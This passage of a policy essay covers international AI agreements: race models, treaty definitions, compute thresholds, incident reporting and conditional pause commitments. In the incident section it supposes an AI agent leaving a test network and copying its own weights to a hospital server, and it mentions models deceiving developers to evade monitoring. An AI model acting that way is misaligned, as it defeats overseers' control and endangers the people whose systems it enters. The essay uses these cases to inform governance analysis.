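Ignorance can also make agreement easier when it hides who will gain. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people choosing a constitutional rule that will last for decades cannot foresee how it will affect them in each case, so they have a reason to choose one that works reasonably well for everybody. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989). He argued that negotiators behind a "veil of uncertainty" find it easier to look for joint gains because they do not know which share of the results to fight for.

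A safety measure would cost Arden and Belmar, the two imaginary states, 6 billion dollars each. It would prevent 20 billion dollars of damage in one of the two countries and none in the other, and neither knows which. Each expects a benefit of 10 billion, so both sign. If scientists discover before the signing that all the benefit will go to Arden, Belmar refuses, and the two states lose a measure that would have prevented 20 billion dollars of damage for 12 billion.

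Economists have found the same effect in models of climate treaties. In *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (1998), Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modelled three countries negotiating either before or after they learn how climate policy will affect each of them. The countries formed smaller coalitions when they negotiated afterwards. In *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (2008), Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph also found that agreements are generally less successful when countries learn before deciding whether to join.

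The result has exceptions. Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo showed in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (2013) that learning harms cooperation mainly by revealing who gains, and that side payments can undo much of this harm. For example, Arden could pay Belmar 10 billion dollars, and each would be 4 billion better off.

Cooper expected better science to help governments agree, but these models show how it could make agreement harder. Cholera was a poor test of that possibility, because Britain knew from the start that quarantine would burden its ships most.

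How uncertain governments are about who would gain from an AI agreement depends on the measure proposed. American companies are clearly ahead, so Beijing has little doubt about who would benefit from locking in current positions. But nobody knows whose model will escape its developers first or whose power grid an AI agent will attack. That is a reason to settle the rules for reporting incidents early. If most serious accidents later turn out to involve one country's models, its government will find a duty to report them much less attractive. Even real uncertainty, however, won't make a government more willing to agree if it feels sure it knows how things will turn out.

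### When knowing more makes an AI race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found another way information can do harm. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20% chance. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

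For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these risks:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability
- 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

In this model, two teams that know neither side's capability gain nothing by cutting corners on safety. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but the extra danger cancels the benefit. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is limited to the size of its lead. A leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

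Ignorance is less safe when μ is 1, which makes skill matter less and cutting corners matter more. The three risks are then 50%, 67% and 67%. Lower enmity can make public information safer than private information. If enmity falls to 0.5 and μ is still 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends it to rival states and allows for luck. In this version, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is less dangerous overall than private information, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Two closely matched states that both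 expect the winner to take nearly everything might therefore do better to exchange safety methods than detailed measurements of what their models can do.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies watch each other as they develop a technology. Disaster strikes, in effect, when the leader crosses a line that nobody can see. Both companies stop at or before a definite point if the risk is high enough compared with the profits, and if each sees at once when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, the companies may instead race until disaster strikes.

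This is an important exception to the lesson of the poker chips. Although the companies do not know where the threshold is, they can hold back because each can react to the other. This ability to react makes verification more valuable, but when the companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

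The same two economists modeled a different race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which safety research advances at a steady pace and disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities get ahead of it. The two companies in the model race if the risk is low, slow down out of self-interest if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Both companies know how large the risk is, whereas states disagree about it.

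Agreement about the risk would not necessarily end the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that all know full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They still race, taking 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule designed to serve their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies would behave this way, but it does show how a race can continue even when all the companies agree about the risk.

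There is a little experimental evidence that rivals' behaviour matters more to people than the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants as competing technology companies and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of losing everything after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

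The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done it, and those who had fallen behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The team looked for these patterns only after its main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, and people might behave differently if one reckless company could ruin everybody.

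### From students to states

The students in Magdeburg stood to lose only €15 each if their group fell short, but the small stakes matter less than they seem to because the formula depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of preventing it. If the loss had been €150, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and even the widest range would have fallen inside it. A government that thinks AI could kill most of its population should be willing to cooperate under enormous uncertainty about the threshold, but a government that expects a manageable accident will not be. Laboratory results cannot be used to determine which belief is right.

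A harder problem is that poker chips in the experiments add up, so one player can make up for another who gives too few. Extra caution at nine AI companies may not make up for recklessness at a tenth. That situation is closer to the race models, in which the winner's safety level alone determines the outcome for everyone. The experiments are therefore better evidence about shared work, such as funding safety research, than about preventing one developer from releasing a dangerous system.

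Most of these models also give the players identical costs and prospects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead models a technology leader and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The result can therefore depend on how hostile and how unequal two states are, which an experiment with ten equal players could not show.

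Unlike the students, states can inspect, make side payments and punish. Barrett and Dannenberg think that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need enforcement such as trade restrictions, because fear of the disaster is not enough.

The students had a big advantage over states because they knew the odds. A spinning wheel made every threshold in the range equally likely. For loss of control over AI, nobody knows what the range is or whether there is a single threshold. In related experiments, cooperation suffered most when players did not know the odds.

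Negotiators can agree on a threshold without knowing where danger begins. Regulators have used 10^26 FLOP to select which AI models to examine, although it is not a measured point of danger. In 2009, climate negotiators agreed to keep warming below 2°C, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists had not established that danger begins there. An agreed threshold gives governments a common target, but it cannot deter a government that doubts that crossing it would be catastrophic.

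## Whether a treaty needs agreed definitions

A compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP lets negotiators regulate dangerous AI without first defining danger. Trying to agree on a definition first can use up all the time available. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force to study the city's use of "automated decision systems". One city agency complained that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. O'Shaughnessy recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022) that by the end of its eighteen months, the task force was still trying to define which systems needed oversight.

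Some treaties have worked for decades without defining their central term, while others would have been useless without a definition. Whether a treaty needs one depends on what the definition is for. It may set which things or activities the treaty covers, name the event after which a government has to act, or give other governments a way to judge whether that government has complied.

Suppose Arden and Belmar, the two imaginary states, promise to tell each other within 72 hours if anyone steals the weights of a frontier model. The term "frontier model" determines which models the promise covers, and a little vagueness does little harm as long as the models thieves most want are clearly included. The word "steals" determines what triggers the duty to report. If an employee takes a copy home without permission, Arden has to know whether that counts as theft and starts the 72 hours. To judge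 whether Arden complied, Belmar would have to find out that a theft happened and when Arden learned of it, and no definition can guarantee that.

### A treaty about space that never defined it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not define outer space, and governments still have not agreed on where it begins. Many specialists put the boundary at 100 kilometres above sea level, while the United States has given astronaut wings to people who flew above about 80 kilometres. The treaty works anyway because most of what it regulates is well above either altitude. Air resistance brings down a satellite at 100 kilometres almost at once, and the International Space Station orbits at about 400 kilometres.

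The treaty's main arms control rule also doesn't depend on where space begins. States may not place nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space. A long-range missile can climb more than 1,000 kilometres, but it falls back without entering orbit, so the superpowers could keep their missiles regardless of where the boundary lay.

The words "in orbit" caused more trouble. In November 1967, a month after the treaty took effect, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit. He argued that this would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Critics thought the treaty prohibited putting a warhead in orbit even briefly. The two governments could leave the edge of space undefined, but this dispute was about the act that the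 treaty prohibited.

Another clause requires a state to consult others before any activity it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their work in space. A vague trigger is weakest when, as here, the state that has to act also decides whether the trigger applies. China consulted nobody before it destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, scattering thousands of pieces of debris.

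### Banning hijacking without defining terrorism

Governments have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. India proposed a comprehensive UN convention in 1996, and the talks remain stuck, largely over whether to exempt people fighting foreign occupation and how to treat states' own armed forces.

States that could not agree on a definition of terrorism made progress by listing specific acts instead. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking covers anyone on board who unlawfully seizes an aircraft in flight by force or threat, whatever their cause. A country that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its prosecutors. The convention does define "in flight" very precisely, as the period from when all the external doors are closed after boarding until one is opened to let people off. Later conventions dealt with hostage-taking,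 bombings and other acts in much the same way.

Treaties that list specific acts tend to cover the kinds of attack that have already happened and miss new ones. States needed another convention in 1971 to cover sabotage of aircraft. They added violence at airports in 1988, after gunmen attacked the Rome and Vienna airports, and agreed in 2010 to cover the use of an airliner as a weapon, nine years after the attacks of 11 September.

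More general wording revives the old dispute over what counts as terrorism. A 1999 convention on terrorist financing broadly describes it as killing civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government to act. Egypt, Jordan and Syria declared that armed struggle against foreign occupation did not count as terrorism, and other governments objected. In 2001 the UN Security Council required every state to punish terrorism but did not define it, which gave governments an excuse to treat their domestic opponents as terrorists. Leaving the scope of a duty open is much more dangerous when states must punish people than when they must hold a meeting.

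An AI treaty could handle misuse the same way, by listing specific acts. States could agree to prosecute anyone who uses a model to design a pathogen for an attack, and to help one another's investigators, without agreeing on what "AI safety" means. The list would probably miss some new danger, so the states would need a quick way to add to it.

### Purpose and lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

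The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose, because a ban based only on a list would not cover a newly invented poison. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can legally keep a tank of chlorine, for example, though the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if a state put it in a bomb.

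Inspectors cannot observe purpose, so the convention also has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules and sets the quantities that trigger duties. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin and mustard gas. It must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon that manufacturers also use to make plastics, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The schedules and quantities determine what states must declare and what inspectors can measure, but the purpose test determines what the treaty covers.

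The convention's purpose-based ban covers chemicals that its schedules omit. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules did not list Novichok agents. The attack still broke the convention because its purpose was to poison someone. States added the agents to the schedules in 2019, which was easier than amending the main treaty. A change to the schedules can pass if no state objects within 90 days, whereas an ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which no state votes against it.

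Defining a weapon by its purpose can lead to disputes about intentions and exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 100 hostages. States argued for years about whether the exception covered such chemicals. In 2021, a majority voted that it did not cover spraying them as an aerosol, but Russia opposed the decision.

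A purpose test would work fairly well for AI misuse but badly for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it. A developer whose model escapes could truthfully say it had built the model to write software. General-purpose models make the problem worse, because the same knowledge of viruses can help both a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist. A treaty covering both misuse and loss of control would need a purpose test for people and a different test for AI systems.

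### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Diplomats have been discussing weapons that attack without human intervention since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose parties decide by consensus. They began with rival definitions. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common one to a 2012 Pentagon directive, which calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. In a 2018 working paper, China proposed a far narrower category, limited to lethal weapons that act without human involvement throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban while giving up almost nothing.

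The negotiators then spent years on individual words. In 2025, critics of "lethal" argued that lethality was an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair tried defining the word and then dropped the definition. He also restored "identify" before "select and engage", although some delegations feared that this would narrow the coverage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Israel complained that the phrase "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad, according to a United Nations transcript.

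On 4 September 2026, the expert group finally adopted a description by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operating the system. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stressed that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The definition of chemical weapons, by contrast, depends on their intended purpose.

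The new wording may have made the coverage less clear. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026), Aurel Sari describes a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they could still be "operating together". In a network where any of several sensors might find the target, it may be impossible to say beforehand which parts make up the weapon. The chair thought the new phrase kept the old meaning while avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently.

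Capability tests can also leave out systems very similar to the ones they describe. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI systems that recommend targets to a human, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Such a system stays outside the definition if an officer approves each recommendation, even if the approval takes only a few seconds and is little more than a formality.

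The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft's description of the weapons the foundation for every later provision. That makes sense for a ban, because an army has to know which weapons it may buy. But settling the description did not lead straight to a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that states could still revise the description. In October, 163 countries backed a UN resolution on the subject, and the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiations with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 21 November, after some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", a conference of the convention's 128 parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. *Countries open path towards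 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept binding rules.

In autumn 2026, states in the talks agreed on a description, with reservations, but the countries that have the technology still did not want a binding treaty. People often cite the talks as an example of how a missing definition can block a treaty, and this outcome weakens that reading. Some of the twelve years of argument about words was probably about whether to have a treaty at all.

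### Training compute as a proxy for danger

A measurable proxy is a number that regulators can check in place of a quality they cannot. Speed limits work this way, since a police officer can measure speed more easily than recklessness. For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, and the thresholds in the main rules differ by a factor of ten.

| Rule | Training compute | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|
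| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add smaller models |
| South Korea's AI law and decree | About 10^26 FLOP | Works together with tests of capability and social impact |
| Chinese standards framework | Near 10^26 FLOP | Marks a separate tier for advanced systems in guidance |
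| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Defines a frontier model. The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Defines a frontier model, with the same revenue line for large developers |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall under the strictest European rules for general-purpose models but below the compute thresholds in South Korea, California and New York. These governments could still exchange information despite this difference. But if they promised one another to test every "frontier model", they would have to agree on a threshold.

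States would also have to agree on which computing counts. A company might use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to have an older model write training data, then 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on it. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 only if generating the data counts. European guidelines generally include the computing used to generate such data. California's definition includes the original training and later modifications but does not mention generating data.

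Even an accurate count of training compute becomes a worse proxy over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 5 × 10^25 after eight months and 10^25 after 27 months. A developer could then match a model at California's threshold today without crossing the European one. Companies can also reduce the training compute they need by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by using more compute when the model answers each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

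Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it would cover ever more models, most of them harmless. Regulators with limited staff will be tempted to raise it instead, so that it covers only the few most advanced systems. That could exempt models that are still dangerous but no longer among the most advanced. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is no safer once ten better models exist.

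China's export controls show the same tension. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. They include AI-driven generation of malicious code, whose export would be banned. The ministry says in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that most entries have specific technical indicators and that it will promptly remove outdated technologies. Frequent revision suits a government protecting an industrial lead. An AI safety treaty would need a reason other than age to remove an entry, such as evidence that defenders had fixed the weaknesses that the technology exploits.

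Other rules try to measure danger more directly. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous. China has drafted a standard with five security levels for AI applications, which assigns each application the strictest level that applies to it, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

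AI companies use capability thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer decides whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. Capability thresholds are closer than compute thresholds to what governments care about, but harder for an outsider to check. The forum accepts that there are no established methods for assessing dangerous autonomous behaviour. A rival also cannot easily tell whether a company's testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

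The chemical weapons treaty suggests a way to combine a compute threshold with a test of capabilities. Training compute would determine which models must be declared and examined, as tonnages do for chemicals under that treaty. The capability test would then determine which of those models need safeguards. Errors in the compute threshold would matter less, because crossing it would lead only to a test, and states could revise it quickly if it were set in an annex. They would still miss a dangerous small model unless they could also examine models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

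### What counts as an AI incident

"Incident" is harder to define than compute, which is at least a number. The term can cover anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a model escaping human control, and some counts include nearly that whole range. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an OECD monitor in which documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. A channel between two governments that carried all of these incidents would have handled more than 20 a day in 2024.

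Existing laws are much more selective, but they select different things. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
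- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Companies normally have 15 days to report such an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" is broader, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights elsewhere. Companies that follow the code should report these breaches within five days. Under China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, whether or not AI was involved.

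The meaning of "catastrophic" is no more settled. California sets the threshold at 50 casualties. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, sets it at more than 1,000 deaths, and the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues sets it at more than a million.

Suppose Arden and Belmar try to avoid these differences with a short text of their own. Each agrees to report, within 72 hours, "any loss of control of a frontier model that causes or threatens serious harm" in the other country. An Arden company then tests an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw, leaves the test network and copies its weights to a hospital server in Belmar. The company's engineers notice six hours later and shut down the copy. The agent read some files on the server but changed nothing, and no patient was harmed.

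Arden's lawyers conclude that there is nothing to report. The engineers regained control, so on a strict definition they never lost it, and the agent was only doing the task it had been given. Belmar's lawyers conclude that Arden has broken the agreement. An uncontrolled system spent six hours inside a hospital's network and could have shut off equipment that kept people alive, so it threatened serious harm. Both readings fit the text of the agreement, but if Belmar discovers the intrusion before Arden mentions it, Belmar may well take Arden's silence for an attempt to hide an attack.

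The laws already in force would differ in much the same way. Under California's list, the company would probably have nothing to report, since nobody died or was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. Under the European code, the copied weights alone would require a report.

Better drafting could remove part of the dispute. Arden and Belmar could follow the example of the hijacking convention and choose an event that an engineer can observe, such as a frontier model running on a computer in the other country without its owner's permission. Nobody would have to decide first whether control was lost or how bad the harm might have been. This definition would produce some trivial reports, perhaps about an agent that used an expired password, and would miss a dangerous escape that stayed inside Arden. It would also leave Belmar dependent on Arden's honesty, a weakness it would share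 with the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

An agreement to set up a telephone line could let either state call about any AI event it considered serious, and require the other to answer. The same wording would be reckless in an agreement to halt training after an incident, because Belmar could halt training at Arden's companies whenever it claimed to be alarmed.

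## Whether parties need the same threat model

Two governments that agree on the exact wording of a rule may still want it for different reasons. For example, two imaginary states, Arden and Belmar, might both order their AI companies to guard their model weights, Arden because it fears terrorists and Belmar because it fears Arden's spies. Both can carry out the order without discussing their reasons. A joint limit on training would be harder to maintain without that discussion.

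### Agreeing on the action and not the reason

In an incompletely theorized agreement, parties agree on what to do but differ on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how people with incompatible beliefs can share a legal system. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. One supporter thinks humans have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can write a law together without deciding who is right. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people are stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more particular one.

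Sunstein also describes how a seven-member commission wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged it to match punishments to what criminals deserved, but the members disagreed about which crimes were worse. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in punishment affected the amount of crime. The commission chose neither theory and relied mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past. This allowed it to finish the guidelines, though Sunstein admits that it may have carried old ignorance and prejudice into them.

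When an agreement leaves theories out, the losers in a dispute give up less. As Sunstein puts it, "They lose a decision, but not the world." A Chinese official could accept tests for dangerous models without conceding that American companies are right about superintelligence. Trump could accept them without taking back what he said about people who predict disaster.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they all condemn murder but argue about abortion. Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" is easy to endorse partly because it does not settle whether a model that evaded shutdown for an afternoon was under control. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers such abstract agreements crucial for writing constitutions. But officials who have to act on a given day need to agree on specific actions.

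Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, applying it to scholars rather than rival states. They wanted scholars working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those working on much more powerful future AI to support the same policies where they could. For instance, both groups might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse. The first group might be worried about criminals and disinformation, and the second about what later systems might do.

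They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon, and they accept that critics may reject either judgement. They also describe the agreements as stopgaps. Two groups that settle on a policy too quickly may cut short a conversation that would have led both to a better policy. A vague promise of "responsible AI development" may also only discourage people from examining their differences, whereas a certification scheme with named tests gives developers something to do.

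The scholars in this case all wanted AI policy to benefit society. Rival governments may want to weaken each other, so it is less clear how many measures they could agree on.

### Five measures and four fears

Governments act on more than fears of misuse and loss of control. Many officials worry more that a rival state will use AI to gain lasting dominance. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) says the Chinese government regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not accept a pause shaped by American firms. Other people fear concentration of power, in which a few company executives or officials use AI to free themselves from elections, courts and competitors.

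The table gives the position that follows most naturally from each fear. Many people have more than one of them.

| Measure | People who fear misuse | People who fear loss of control | People who fear a rival's dominance | People who fear concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | For, because thieves could remove safeguards | For, because it makes escape harder | For at home, against helping the rival | Divided, because it stops thieves but keeps models in few hands |
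| Testing before release | For | For, but they also want tests before internal use | For at home, if tests are quick and foreigners stay out | For, if testers are independent of companies and governments |
| Incident notice | For | For | Keen to receive it, wary of giving it | For, if the public also hears |
| Limiting training | Mildly for | Strongly for | Against, unless the limit holds back the rival at least as much | Divided, because it prevents unrivalled AI but needs intrusive monitoring |
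| Restricting open weights | For | Mostly for | Depends on whose models gain users | Mostly against |

Testing and incident notification come closest to having everyone's support. A government can test models even when its motive is rivalry. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing regime for American models as part of Washington's bid for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it never trusts China, shares frontier models with it or slows down.

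States can support the same measure and still have nothing to coordinate. Every government wants its own companies' model weights to be safe from theft, but its spies may want to be able to steal a rival's. Arden and Belmar can therefore both improve their security while refusing to help each other. Cyber tools cause a similar problem. Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that both countries have a stake in AI doing what its makers intend, but many dangerous uses also have military or intelligence value. The agency that protects a country's power grid and the agency that plans attacks on foreign grids may want different things from the same talks.

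People who fear different dangers sometimes want opposite rules. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and users can strip out the safeguards. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic therefore wants developers to keep the most capable models closed, while someone who fears that three companies will control the economy wants those models published so that everyone can have a copy. These two people may disagree about the rule even if they agree on every fact about the technology. A compromise might let developers publish a model a year after its first release, once defenders have had time to prepare, but each side would still have to accept some of the danger it fears.

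Rivalry makes this dispute worse. Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing weights, so Beijing would have reason to suspect that an American proposal to restrict open models was really about market share. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. She recommends that each side learn what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears. Judges can keep their theories to themselves and still trust the court, but when rival governments don't explain their reasons, each has to guess the other's and often assumes the worst.

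### How a conditional commitment works

These groups disagree about limiting training because some would have to give up something now to prevent a danger they doubt. A conditional commitment restricts them only if the agreed sign of danger appears, so they can make one without resolving all of that dispute.

Arden and Belmar start by choosing a warning sign. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments negotiate "when to brake" instead of how fast AI should move. Her candidate signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual jumps in computing use. She also lists development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. All of these should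 appear before a model can copy itself or evade control, because by then a pause might come too late.

The two states then agree how to measure the sign. If they choose the share of research that AI does on its own, they have to decide whether work counts as supervised when a human approves each step after a brief look, and who may examine a company's records. Tests of a model's abilities are also hard to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that rewording a test can significantly change a model's results.

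Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to first ask what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, then design tests to provide it. One possibility is a randomised trial that gives some beginners the AI model and others only ordinary sources, then compares how many complete the steps needed to make a pathogen. The trial could use a harmless organism. A government that dismisses written tests might find this kind of result harder to dismiss.

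Next, Arden and Belmar agree on the response. "Slow development" is too vague, because each could claim to be doing it already. They need to list which training runs would stop, who would give the order, how soon it would take effect and what would allow work to resume. It helps to do this before either knows whose company will trigger the response.

They also need a way to check compliance. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying is the better choice. If Belmar would gain $10 billion by secretly continuing and has a 40% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $25 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would halve the required penalty. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing of data centres, then inspections, then mechanisms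 built into the chips.

### Why a sceptic and a worrier can both sign

Suppose a joint pause would cost Arden and Belmar $50 billion each. If the danger is real, the pause would save each of them $80 billion in damage. Arden puts the chance that the danger is real at 70%, and Belmar puts it at 1%.

Arden would accept an immediate pause because it expects to save $56 billion at a cost of $50 billion. Belmar refuses because it expects to save only $0.8 billion. But if a reliable sign would appear in time whenever the danger was real, and never otherwise, both could promise to pause when they saw it. The pause would then be worth $30 billion to each. Arden thinks the danger is 70% likely to be real, so it values the promise at $21 billion. Belmar puts the probability at 1% and values the promise at $0.3 billion. Both agree, Belmar because it thinks it will almost certainly never have to pay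 for a pause, and Arden because it expects both of them to pay for one if the danger is real.

Belmar's expected gain is small, so the preparations have to be cheap. It would refuse if it had to spend $500 million on monitoring, or if it didn't trust the warning sign that would trigger a pause. Suppose Arden proposes to pause whenever a model deceives its testers. Belmar thinks this has a 50% chance of happening but would indicate real danger in only one case out of 50. A pause would then save Belmar an average of $1.6 billion and cost it $50 billion, so signing has an expected net cost of about $24 billion. Belmar would rather pause only after an AI agent disables a power grid, which Arden considers far too late.

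States with different threat models will also disagree about which signs should trigger action. A worried state wants early signs, even if some are false alarms, while a sceptical state wants a sign that only a real emergency could produce. The Center for American Progress proposes that Washington and Beijing define the "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development. They could easily agree on that phrase, but a government worried about bioterrorism would look for different evidence of such a threat than one worried about automated AI research.

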